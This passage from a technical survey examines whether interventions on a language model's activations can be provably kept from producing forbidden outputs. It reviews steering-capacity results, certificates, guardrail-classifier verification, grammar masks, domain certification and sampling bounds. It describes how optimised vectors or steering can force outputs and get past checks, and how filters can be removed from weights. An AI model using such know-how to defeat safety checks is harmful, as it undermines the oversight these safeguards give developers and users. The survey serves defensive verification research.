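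The exact numbers are uncertain because Fort's text defines success as a complete match, but a caption describes the plotted quantity as the fraction of target tokens predicted correctly. If the caption is right, half of the tokens at length $t_{\max}$ were wrong, and the longest sequence an intervention can control exactly is shorter than $t_{\max}$.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues later got similar numbers in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025). They placed one trainable vector in front of a text and adjusted it until the unchanged model could reproduce the text. They tested this on books, recent fan fiction and random dictionary words.

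| Model | Width | Tokens per position (Fort) | Most random-word tokens from one vector (Kuratov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | – | 792 |

The Llama result works out to about five coordinates per token, so this newer model needs fewer coordinates to control each token than any model Fort tested. Capacity also grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens.

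These reproductions may contain errors. Kuratov and colleagues required 99% accuracy and predicted each token from the correct preceding text. A text of 1,568 tokens could therefore contain 15 errors, and in free generation the first error might make the rest wrong too. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) requires perfect reconstruction. It also suggests that such vectors may work by brittle steering, such as capturing the model's attention, rather than by storing information that the model can use flexibly. This distinction matters for text compression, but a negative guarantee fails if the intervention produces the ruled-out output by any mechanism.

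Fluent text is easier to produce than random text. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of a book from one vector, about twice as many as for random words. The limit depended on how improbable the whole text was under the model, rather than on its length. A forbidden reply in ordinary prose may therefore need much less control than Fort's random strings.

Neither method put a fixed limit on the size of the change, and Fort's law has no term for size. The results therefore count against guarantees meant to hold for any change at even one position, but they don't show how small a successful change could be. Jiang and Haghtalab had proved that if an intervention controls every position, then for any final residual stream there are activations that produce it. These experiments show that ordinary optimisation can find effective activations at a single position.

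Counting rules out some outputs, even if the intervention can change an activation by any amount. One activation in Pythia-1.4B consists of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each, so it has at most $2^{32{,}768}$ possible values. With a fixed prompt and greedy decoding, each value leads to one continuation. There are about $2^{34{,}360}$ possible continuations of 2,200 tokens, so fewer than one in $2^{1{,}500}$ can be reached by changing that activation. This proves that nearly all texts this long are out of reach, but it doesn't identify any of them.

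### How models resist smaller changes

Models often keep writing coherent text after moderate steering. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied why in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They rotated an activation while keeping its length fixed, and measured how fast the activation a few layers later changed in response. Where it changes slowly, the layers are pressing nearby activations together.

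Activations from ordinary text lay in slow regions, which the researchers call basins. In random directions, the speed peaked after a rotation of about 90 degrees, which moves the activation by 1.41 times its length. Barriers, where the speed was higher, separated the basins of different natural activations. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones mostly shared one basin. Barrier height alone distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

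This is encouraging for a verifier, because a certificate is easier to obtain where the later layers shrink a change. But a slow average rate over random directions doesn't bound the rate in the fastest direction, and curvature can differ between directions by a factor of thousands, as in the steering Hessian measurements described earlier. Many of the basin experiments also removed the preceding text to isolate the feed-forward layers.

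Basins can also make an intervention more effective. When Finlayson and colleagues steered only the first token of Llama 3 8B Instruct's reply into the refusal basin, the later tokens followed without further steering, and the model refused to explain why the sky is blue. A guarantee that covers a change at only one position can therefore fail for the whole reply.

The same researchers steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese at layer 16, using 10,000 held-out tokens from Wikipedia. With one tuned strength, the next token was Chinese in 68% of cases and clearly not Chinese in 11%. The rest were neutral, such as punctuation. Choosing the best strength separately for each case still left 4.4% not Chinese. Most of these were half-finished words, which stayed English at every strength tried.

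### How far steering goes before it damages the model

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured the trade-off between steering's effect and benchmark performance in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The steering vectors were the usual differences of average activations, and they targeted seven behaviours, including refusal, flattery and resistance to shutdown. For each behaviour, Raj chose the coefficient with the largest effect that kept the loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a set limit, then tested it unchanged on new questions. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases for each limit.

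| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases with any steering | Cases that kept both the effect and the budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The behavioural effects mostly held up, and the failures were mainly failures to meet the capability budget. When the budget was 1 point, some of these failures may reflect statistical noise, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the budget.

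Across the distinct settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect, so random sampling would have missed this increase.

The benchmarks missed some of the damage. With the 3-point budget, accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Effects on multiple-choice answers also didn't always appear in free writing. There, the average refusal score was 2.51 out of 4 with steering towards refusal and 2.62 without steering, though another direction might still increase refusal.

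### Comparing certified and practical sizes

The GPT-2 certificates of Zhang and colleagues allow each coordinate to change by up to 0.002. With 768 coordinates, the change at each token has a length of at most $0.002\times\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.055. Steering vectors can be far longer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) used vectors with lengths of 210.8 in Qwen2.5-7B and 20.2 in Llama-3.1-8B.

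Dividing these lengths by 0.055 gives about 3,800 and 370, but neither ratio means much, because the length an intervention needs depends on the scale of the residual stream. If a developer multiplies everything a model writes to its residual stream by ten, the normalisation steps divide the factor out and the model behaves as before (ignoring the small constant $\varepsilon$), but every intervention has to be ten times as long for the same effect. Different models have different scales, and within one model the stream usually grows from layer to layer. A fair ratio therefore compares lengths measured in the same way, at the same layer and token positions of the same model.

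Shih and colleagues report such a ratio. They gave each model ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then added a steering vector at the last prompt token to restore the task. They compared this vector with the natural change, which is the difference between that token's activations with correct and with shuffled examples. The steering vector was 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama.

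At full length, the vectors produced 54% and 82% of the gain from a reference intervention in the two models. The reference intervention replaced the last token's activation after every remaining layer. When shortened to the natural length, the vectors produced only 0.7% and 1.7% of that gain, shifting the log-probability margin between the right answer and an alternative by 0.03 to 0.04. These figures are averages over 64 prompts per model, for one vector and one layer each, so they don't bound the largest effect that a change of natural length could have.

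Another experiment in the same work shows that small changes can have large effects. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write out the state of a puzzle after every move. They then shifted one token's activation by the average difference between two states, using only 16 directions. The model continued from the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random directions. For this model, a guarantee that changes of natural size cannot produce this behaviour would be false.

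Dividing an intervention's size by the activation's length gives another common scale. For the input to a GPT-2 attention head, that length is about $\sqrt{768}$, or 28, before learned scaling. The table lists each size in the units its source supports.

| Result | Where the change acts | Size | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, certificates | GPT-2 small, all positions before the first layer | Up to 0.055 per token | Top next token certified for 20 of 50 prompts |
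| Zhang and colleagues, search | The same | The same | Top next token changed for 5 of 50 prompts |
| Ataei, proof | GPT-2 small, input to one attention head | 0.2% of the activation's length | Bound on one head's output, with an error below 10% of its range |
| Raj, experiment | Models with 7–8 billion parameters, seven depths | 20% of the stream's average length | Steering one behaviour shifts another by 0.6 to 3.6 points on average |
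| Shih and colleagues, experiment | Models with 7–8 billion parameters, last prompt token | 26 or 77 times the natural change | 54% to 82% of the reference gain |

On this relative scale, Raj's changes were about 100 times as large as those for which Ataei obtained tight bounds on every head, though the two results still differ in model, place and kind of output. Ladner and Althoff verified a sparse autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 6 with changes of up to 0.5 per coordinate, so size alone does not prevent verification. However, their proof does not extend past that layer.

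Only the two GPT-2 next-token results match in every respect. At 0.002 per coordinate, 25 of the 50 prompts remain undecided. At 0.001, the guarantee is false for 2 prompts and only 2 more are undecided, if one accepts the certificates' sampled error terms. The number of false guarantees could be higher, because searches can miss counterexamples. In a toy model with eight input coordinates, Zhang and colleagues checked every corner of the box and found that their search had missed a counterexample in one of 24 cases.

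### Where a true guarantee could exist

If the perturbation set allows any change at one position, we probably can't rule out a particular next token, because changing a single position can determine dozens of tokens. If the set is a small ball, whether we can rule out a token depends on the prompt's margin. For some GPT-2 prompts, even changes of 0.001 per coordinate can replace the top token, but this doesn't show that they can produce a particular token. We can allow larger perturbations when ruling out one token that starts far behind than when requiring the top token to stay the same.

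Limiting the number of free directions in an intervention may help more than limiting its size. Fort's law predicts that one free coordinate in Pythia-1.4B controls about a sixteenth of a token. A token from that vocabulary takes about 16 bits to specify, so one coordinate controls roughly one bit, enough to choose between two outputs. This prediction extrapolates from experiments that left more than a hundred coordinates free. If it is even roughly right, a single steering vector cannot make the model produce most tokens at any coefficient, but it can probably still produce tokens that were already fairly likely, such as the first word of a refusal.

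The half-finished words that stayed English are good candidates for a proof along one direction. But if the top token in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' large-coefficient limit is Chinese, these words would eventually switch too, so a guarantee would need an upper limit on the coefficient to be true. When the developer controls the vector, a capability budget like Raj's is a practical way to set that limit, but an attacker who needs only one forbidden reply has no reason to respect it.

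## Can a guarantee cover a whole response instead of one token?

A proof about the next token holds for one text, the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. If the model writes a different token, every later step has a different input, and the proofs for the original text no longer apply. The intervention also usually acts at each step, so a proof for the hundredth token has to cover changes at every steered position before it.

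### When separate proofs add up

With greedy decoding, we can certify a whole response one token at a time. Suppose the unmodified model answers a prompt with 200 tokens, and we prove that each one stays the top token for every $\delta$ in $S$, given the tokens before it. The first token is then the same under every intervention in $S$, so the second step always starts from the same text, and the same reasoning applies to every later token. The proofs still hold if the intervention changes from step to step, as long as each proof allows for every combination of interventions at earlier positions.

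Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, call this property stability. They study attackers who tamper with training data rather than activations, but in both cases a certificate for one token is unsound if the attacker can change an earlier one. The certified radius of a sequence is therefore the smallest radius of any token in it. In one of their tests, the guarantee covered eight tokens.

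Stability is stricter than most safety claims require. In one of Ghitu and Wicker's examples, a safe cleaning tip begins with "You", and a dangerous one, which mixes bleach with ammonia, begins with "To". Changing only the first word does no harm, but it breaks stability. They define a second property, validity, which means that the attacker cannot produce a specified harmful output, and which can be easier to prove. To show that a greedy response never begins with a particular sentence, we only need to find one position where the sentence's next token cannot rank first, given the tokens before it. But the model could still give the same advice in other words, or after a different opening.

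### The tree of continuations

To exclude a token anywhere in a response, we have to consider every text that could come before it. These texts form a tree, with each branch adding one token. With greedy decoding and a single steering coefficient $\alpha$, the tree branches only where varying $\alpha$ changes the top token. If the first token is the same for all $\alpha$ below 3.1 and a different one for all $\alpha$ above it, the verifier can follow the two ranges separately. Close to 3.1, the bounds will probably be too loose to show which token is on top, so the verifier has to follow both branches.

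Under sampling, every branch has a positive probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ continuations of ten tokens. A bound for a single step extends to the whole response if it holds at every one of these prefixes. If the probability that the next token is forbidden never exceeds $p$, for any prefix and any intervention in $S$, then the probability of at least one forbidden token in $n$ steps is at most

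$$1-(1-p)^n\le np.$$

With $p=0.0001$ and 1,000 tokens, this is 9.5%. Keeping the total below one in a million requires $p$ to be about $10^{-9}$. For a single forbidden token, this means a margin of about 20.7 at every prefix, compared with 9.2 for $p=0.0001$.

Checking only the prefixes that are likely without the intervention isn't enough, because the intervention can make other prefixes likely. Suppose the bound of 0.0001 holds along the model's usual response, but the intervention gives an unusual opening a probability of 20%, and the forbidden token has a probability of 90% after that opening. The forbidden token then appears in at least 18% of responses. We can leave some prefixes unchecked if we prove that their total probability is at most $q$ under every intervention in $S$, and then add $q$ to the bound for the whole response.

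*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a fixed model's response to a fixed prompt fails a chosen check. The program explores the tree of possible responses and adds up the exact probabilities of finished responses that pass, finished responses that fail, and texts that are still unfinished. At each step it takes the most likely unresolved text and extends it by one token or, if it is finished, checks it. If 60% of the probability has passed, 5% has failed and 35% is unfinished, the true probability of failure is between 5% and 40%. These bounds are valid whenever the program stops. The researchers tested it on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

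To cover an intervention, the program would have to replace each probability with an upper limit over $S$, and the slack would multiply along each branch. If an intervention can move every logit by up to 0.1, it can multiply a token's probability by at most $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. Over 100 tokens, the maximum factor is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. A particular text with an original probability of $10^{-30}$ would still be extremely unlikely, but the limit for a whole category of texts could easily exceed 100%.

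### Defining the forbidden behaviour

Nobody has a formal definition of deception or dangerous advice, so a proof about either has to use a substitute that a program can evaluate, such as a list of tokens, a grammar or a classifier. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure. Their bounds therefore apply only to the check the user chooses.

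The guarantee inherits the errors of that check. For a classifier,

$$P(\text{harmful})\le P(\text{flagged})+P(\text{harmful but not flagged}).$$

A proof can limit the first term. Developers usually estimate the second from test data, which may not resemble what the model writes under an intervention. A classifier that misses 2% of harmful test examples could miss all the harmful texts a steered model produces if steering favours the kind the classifier misses.

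Actions are easier to specify than prose. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) checks the actions a language model proposes, such as deleting a file, against formal conditions, without verifying the model itself. In a test environment, the checker blocked 67% of deliberately inserted unsafe actions and no legitimate deletions, while a list of banned patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. A proof assistant had verified the checking step, but the remaining third of the unsafe actions got through because the conditions did not cover them.

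### Verifying a guardrail classifier

Many developers use a guardrail classifier, a second model that flags harmful text. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (*Beyond Red-Teaming*, 2026) try to prove that such a classifier never misses anything in a region of harmful activations. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran 10,000 toxic prompts from a public dataset through each. They then drew a box around the activations that feed into the classifier's last step, which computes a weighted sum and converts it to a score between 0 and 1.

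Interval bounds are exact for a single weighted sum over a box, and the classifier's score rises with that sum. Checking the point with the lowest sum is therefore enough to tell whether the classifier flags the whole box. Kezins and colleagues also rotated the boxes to fit the data more closely and tried several smaller boxes around clusters of prompts.

The proof failed in every configuration for all three classifiers. However, some of the toxic prompts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the threshold for flagging. A single box around all the prompts includes these points, so its proof had to fail, and running the classifier on the prompts would have revealed the same errors. For Llama, even a successful proof would have covered little, because a box drawn from 9,900 toxic prompts contained only 23% of the 100 held back.

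They also fitted bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the activations and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier flags. The table compares these calculations with the classifier's performance on 100 toxic and 100 harmless test prompts. The stricter threshold is low enough to catch every toxic test prompt.

| Classifier | Fitted distribution flagged, standard threshold | Toxic test prompts flagged, standard threshold | Fitted distribution flagged, stricter threshold | Harmless test prompts flagged, stricter threshold |
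|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 86% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% | 80% | 3% |

These percentages are exact for the fitted distributions but only estimates for real prompts. The large gaps for BERT and Llama suggest the distributions fit poorly.

The proof method leaves most of the path from text to score unverified because it doesn't cover the transformer layers that turn a prompt into an activation. A new toxic prompt may produce an activation outside the box. The researchers also can't turn a failing activation back into text, so some failures may not correspond to any prompt. That isn't a problem if an intervention can set the classifier's activations directly. For changes just before the final step, the same calculation gives an exact guarantee.

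### Replacing the model with an automaton

Another proposal avoids exploring the tree by replacing the language model with a weighted automaton. This is a much simpler machine, whose memory is a short list of numbers. Each token $\sigma$ multiplies the list by a fixed matrix $M_\sigma$, so the probability of a text is

$$\nu M_{\sigma_1}M_{\sigma_2}\cdots M_{\sigma_n}\tau,$$

where $\nu$ and $\tau$ are fixed starting and ending vectors. To find the total probability of all texts that avoid a token $t$, let $A$ be the sum of the matrices for every other token. If repeated multiplication by $A$ shrinks every vector towards zero, the answer is $\nu(I-A)^{-1}\tau$, which covers texts of every length in one calculation.

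In the smallest case, the automaton has one state. Suppose that at each step it ends the text with probability 0.001, writes $t$ with probability 0.0001 and otherwise writes some other token. The probability of finishing without $t$ is $0.001/(1-0.9989)$, or 90.9%, so $t$ appears in 9.1% of texts.

Agarwal and colleagues describe how to build such an automaton from a transformer with one attention layer. They first rewrite attention as a running calculation that reads one token at a time. This works for one query, but the next position has a new query, so the calculation has to start again from the first token. Then, using only the model's outputs, they build a table with a row for every possible beginning and a column for every possible ending. Each cell contains the model's output for that combination. Finally, they compress the table into a small automaton.

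A result about the automaton carries over to the model only with a proved limit on their difference. If the automaton gives the forbidden texts a total probability of $a$, and the two machines' probabilities differ by at most $D$ in total over all texts, the model's probability is at most $a+D$. Agarwal and colleagues divide $D$ into the error on texts up to a chosen length and an allowance for longer ones. Both parts are hard to bound:

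- The compression theorem limits the error for each short text separately. Adding this up over all texts of ten tokens could multiply it by $10^{50}$.
- The allowance for longer texts is twice the model's probability of writing them. This is enough only if the automaton gives them no more weight than the model does, which also needs a proof.

An intervention changes the model's probabilities, so $D$ would have to be valid for every $\delta$ in $S$.

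With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, the table also has about $10^{20}$ entries. Agarwal and colleagues instead suggest sampling texts to compare a model with an automaton, but that gives a statistical estimate, and the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with length. They have not applied the method to a real transformer.

### Grammar masks

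Developers can also enforce the guarantee after the network, where it doesn't depend on the activations. A grammar mask is a program that runs before each token is chosen. It finds the tokens that could still lead to a complete text in a given grammar, such as the rules for a data format, and sets the probability of all the others to zero.

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give a short proof that a grammar mask keeps every finished output in the grammar. The mask permits a token only if the resulting text can still be completed, and it permits the end-of-text token only when the text is already complete. The proof doesn't use the logits, so it holds for any intervention inside the network, of any size and at any layer. It assumes that the intervention can't alter the mask or the sampling program, and that the network still produces usable numbers. If the model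 reaches a length limit before finishing, the output may be only the beginning of a valid text.

The mask itself can contain mistakes. In *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) used the proof assistant Lean to verify a masking algorithm called GreatGramma. They found that the published version could let a text end partway through an item. For a pattern that allows "a", "aba" and "ababa", it also accepted "ab". They corrected the error and proved that the new version permits exactly the tokens that can still lead to a valid text. The proof requires a separator, such as a space or new line, that can go between any two items without changing the meaning. Python and YAML may not satisfy this condition because their spacing carries meaning.

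A mask excludes outputs by their form, not their meaning. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes the guarantee as concerning "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". If a grammar requires a city, a number of days and a temperature unit, but allows any string as the city, the model can write dangerous advice in that field. Restricting the city to a fixed list prevents this, but it also prevents the model from naming a city that the developer left out.

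Masking also distorts the relative probabilities of valid texts. In an example from Alpay and Senturk, the only valid texts are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and with "b" 40% of the time. It stops after "a" 10% of the time, but follows "b" with "a" only 1% of the time. So "ba" makes up 6.25% of the valid texts that the unmasked model writes. The masked model writes "ba" 40% of the time, because the mask permits both openings and then forces each one to a valid ending.

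### Checking a text against a second model

For free text, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use a second model to limit the probability of each possible response. This guide model $G$ is small and trained only on text about the permitted subject, such as medicine. It never sees the user's prompt $x$, so the prompt can't manipulate it directly. The procedure, called VALID, has three steps:

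1. Sample a response $y$ of $N$ tokens from the main model $L$.
2. Return it if $L(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}G(y)$, where $k$ is a chosen strictness setting.
3. Otherwise try again, up to $T$ attempts in total, and then decline to answer.

The bound follows directly. If $y$ fails the check, the system never returns it. If it passes, each attempt returns it with probability at most $L(y\mid x)$, which the check has just limited to $2^{kN}G(y)$. Over $T$ attempts, the probability of returning $y$ is therefore at most

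$$T\cdot2^{kN}\cdot G(y).$$

Emde and colleagues prove this for every possible prompt. The proof requires only that the check use the distribution the system sampled from, so it also covers interventions on the main model. Let $L_\delta$ be the distribution under intervention $\delta$. If the check uses $L_\delta(y\mid x)$, the same bound holds for every $\delta$, however large, as long as the intervention does not change $G$ or the check.

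The guarantee fails if the check uses an unmodified copy of the main model, although that may seem safer. Take a forbidden text of 20 tokens with $G(y)=2^{-200}$, and set $k=4$ and $T=1$. The bound is then $2^{80}\times2^{-200}=2^{-120}$. Suppose the unmodified model gives the text a probability of $2^{-150}$ and an intervention raises this to one half. The unmodified probability is below the bound, so a check that uses it accepts the text, and the system returns the text half the time. A check that uses the actual probability rejects the text, because one half is above the bound.

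The system should therefore record each token's probability as it samples, after applying the intervention, the temperature and any mask. Under greedy decoding the response has a probability of 1, whatever the softmax values are. If the system can't record reliable probabilities, it can use 1 for every text. The bound then holds for any intervention, but the check rejects more legitimate answers.

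The bound applies to one exact text, but a forbidden subject includes an enormous number of texts. Adding up the bounds for all forbidden texts of length $N$ gives $T\cdot2^{kN}$ times the probability that the guide writes any of them. With $k=5.35$ and $N=20$, the factor $2^{kN}$ is about $10^{32}$. This value of $k$ best separated medical from other text. No one can measure whether the guide's probability is small enough to offset such a large factor. Emde and colleagues call the sum intractable and instead report the largest bound over a finite set of off-topic examples.

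In their medical test, the main model was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. Keeping every off-topic example below $10^{-5}$ meant rejecting 15% of legitimate answers. They measured the effect on usefulness with the PubMedQA medical benchmark, counting a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly and the check accepted the reference answer. The score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% at a limit of $10^{-5}$, and to 47.7% at $10^{-10}$. They estimate that a service with ten requests per second would need a limit of about $10^{-9}$ to expect one such response a year.

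The guide also evaluates the response without the question, so it can't detect that "once a year" is a reasonable answer about filing a tax report but not about showering. Because the guide is so small, it often can't distinguish a sentence from its opposite. The method can therefore keep a medical assistant from discussing tax fraud, but not from giving dangerous medical advice.

### Guarantees inside and outside the network

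| Guarantee | Interventions covered | What it excludes | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that every token stays on top | Those in $S$, which has to be small with current methods | Any change to one greedy response | None, unless developers retrain the model to tighten the bounds |
| Grammar mask | Any inside the network | Every finished text outside the grammar | Less freedom of expression and distorted choices |
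| Domain certification | Any on the main model, if the check uses the actual sampling probabilities | High probabilities for individual off-topic texts | 6.7 points on PubMedQA at a limit of $10^{-5}$ |

The outside guarantees cover far larger interventions, but they hold only while the extra programs are running. Wadhwa and colleagues note that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its filters. Someone who can change activations because they control the whole machine can also remove them. Outside guarantees therefore suit a developer's own steering better, or a service that lets customers set a coefficient but not replace the sampling program. A proof about the network itself holds for the weights wherever they run, apart from differences in rounding, but only for interventions in $S$.

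A mask can also make the inside proof much easier by shrinking the tree of possible outputs. Suppose the grammar allows 50 cities, 7 numbers of days and 2 temperature units, and that each choice takes one token. The model then has 700 possible outputs but only 401 choice points: one for the city, 50 for the number of days and 350 for the unit. At each of the 350 unit choices, a verifier would only have to bound the margin between two tokens instead of comparing one token with the whole vocabulary.

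## Can sampling or a learned model replace a worst-case proof?

Worst-case proofs about whole responses are infeasible for large models, so a developer may have to accept a weaker guarantee. Its value depends on what is random in it. The developer can fix the intervention and sample responses, sample interventions, or add random noise to the activations. The developer can also train a second model to recognise dangerous activations, and that model's errors depend on its training data.

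### Sampling the responses

Suppose a developer fixes a prompt and an intervention, draws 1,000 responses and finds none harmful. A high rate of harm would make this result very unlikely, so the result gives an upper limit on the rate. The usual way to calculate the limit is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply to harmful outputs. After $n$ independent samples without a harmful one, the limit at confidence $1-\alpha$ is

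$$q\le 1-\left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error, not a steering coefficient. At 99% confidence, 1,000 clean samples give an upper limit of 0.53% on the rate. A limit of one in a million requires about 5.3 million clean samples. The formula halves $\alpha$ because the interval also has a lower end. Someone who needs only the upper limit can use the full $\alpha$, which lowers the 0.53% limit to 0.46%.

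A rate well below 0.53% can still matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five chat models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. If a request gets a harmful answer at a rate of one in 10,000, a test with 1,000 samples will include no harmful answers about 90% of the time.

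To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues steer the model towards harmful answers and then correct for the steering. They weight each sampled harmful response by its probability under the ordinary model divided by its probability under the steered one. For example, a response with probability 0.0001 under the ordinary model and 0.1 under the steered model gets a weight of 0.001. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling.

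The estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be too low, so it isn't an upper limit. Suppose nine tenths of the ordinary model's harmful answers are of a kind that the steered model writes only once in a million responses. A thousand steered samples will almost certainly contain none of them, and the estimate will be about ten times too low. Angell and colleagues mix some of the ordinary model's probabilities into each step so that every response stays possible. But an equal mixture could still make a particular 100-token response up to $2^{100}$ times less likely than it is under the ordinary model.

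These results all apply to a single intervention. A developer can test 100 coefficients with 1,000 samples each and divide the permitted error among them. This raises the limit for each coefficient only from 0.53% to 0.99%, but it leaves the coefficients in between untested.

### Why a lower bound on harm can't show safety

The strict results of Nazeri and colleagues involve no sampling error. Their program searches the tree of possible responses, as the BEAVER program of Wadhwa and colleagues does, but adds up only the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. It prioritises likely continuations whose activations point in a direction associated with harmful replies. If that direction is badly chosen, the total is smaller but still a valid lower limit on the probability of a harmful response.

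The table shows results at temperature 1, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens and the program considering the ten most likely tokens at each step. For three of the requests, a response counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list.

| Model and request | Proved lower limit | Upper limit from sampling, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive for peaceful use | $2.3\times10^{-14}$ | 26% |
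| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive for a bomb | $4.3\times10^{-7}$ | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, software for breaking into Wi-Fi | $7.9\times10^{-10}$ | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, how to rob a bank | $1.8\times10^{-8}$ | 10.2% |

Ordinary sampling found nothing harmful in any of these cases, so its lower limit was zero. Its upper limits were loose because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 12 to 70 responses.

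A lower bound counts only the harm that the search has already found. For Phi-4, the figure of $2.3\times10^{-14}$ is consistent with the unexplored part of the tree containing almost no further harm or a great deal. Wadhwa and colleagues likewise argue that such a bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. BEAVER also gives an upper bound on harm, but to prove a bound of one in a million, it would have to resolve all but a millionth of the total probability.

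The BEAVER tests limited responses to 32 tokens and counted a prompt as "safe" if the total probability of responses that violated the check was at most 10%. On 300 prompts meant to provoke toxic text, BEAVER proved 142 safe and 54 risky for Qwen3-4B, leaving an average of 22% of the probability unresolved. For Llama-3.3-70B, it proved one safe and 279 risky.

Wadhwa and colleagues also combine exact bounds for each prompt with random sampling of prompts. In a test of whether models leak email addresses, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their collection are risky for each model. The same combination could work for a negative guarantee. If a verifier proved the guarantee for all of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, we could be 99% confident that the verifier can prove the guarantee for at least 99.47% of prompts from the same source.

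### Why random interventions miss the dangerous ones

Sampling interventions instead of responses bounds the fraction of the perturbation set that causes harm. In high dimensions, this fraction can be negligible even when the set contains an effective steering vector.

The squared components of a vector add up to its squared length, and in a random direction each component has an equal share of that total on average. At width 4,096, a random change therefore typically has $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$ of its length along any direction chosen in advance. The chance that it has at least a tenth of its length pointing that way is below one in ten billion.

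Suppose a safe token's margin is 5 and falls by 0.5 for each unit moved along one direction, and no other direction affects it. A steering vector slightly longer than 10 along that direction gives the forbidden token the higher score. A random change of the same length typically shifts the margin by about 0.08, and the most harmful of a million lowers it by about 0.4, so all million tests pass. The Clopper–Pearson limit correctly bounds the harmful fraction of random changes of this length at about 5.3 in a million, but an attacker has no reason to choose at random.

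For a single coefficient, sampling works better. If the coefficient ranges from 0 to 8 and 1,000 random values all pass, the failing values make up less than 0.53% of the range with 99% confidence. They could still fill an interval 0.04 wide.

### Mapping what a user can reach

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GENCTRL*, use random inputs to estimate the whole reachable set. They divide a measured property of the output, such as its formality, into $N$ categories and ignore any category that the sampled inputs produce with probability below $p$. Each of the others escapes $m$ samples with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. To find all of them with confidence $1-\delta$ (where $\delta$ is now a chance of error), it is enough to draw

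$$m\ge\max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

samples. With ten categories, $p=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 104. The formula requires no knowledge of the model, but its guarantee depends on how the experimenter draws the inputs. An output that only rare inputs can produce counts as unreachable.

Cheng and colleagues also ask which outputs a user can reach from nearly any opening prompt. For formality, they sampled 61 opening prompts and 204 conversations for each, 12,444 in all, and kept only the categories that appeared for every prompt. The overall confidence was 95%. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range of formality within five turns, while SmolLM3-3B covered 57%. Without examples, none of the three covered the full range. Larger Qwen models generally did better than smaller ones.

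The theorem limits how many categories the estimate wrongly includes. Cheng and colleagues state that the estimate never wrongly excludes one, but this doesn't follow from their method. A category that users can reach from 95% of openings has about a 4% chance of appearing for all 61, so the estimate would usually drop it. The label "not controllable" therefore means only that an output failed to appear for at least one opening.

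In a task that asked for an even or an odd number, the estimate for Gemma3-4B under greedy decoding included only one of the two. The estimate for SmolLM3-3B included neither, although the model's average accuracy was high. When the researchers sampled tokens instead, the estimates for all three models included both.

These experiments vary the prompts, but the method also allows the steering to vary. If an experimenter drew coefficients uniformly at random from 0 to 8 with $p=0.05$, the guarantee would not cover any behaviour that appears only in a range narrower than 0.4. Lowering $p$ to one in a million would take about 3.7 million samples, even with only two categories (harmful and harmless).

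### Adding noise to the model

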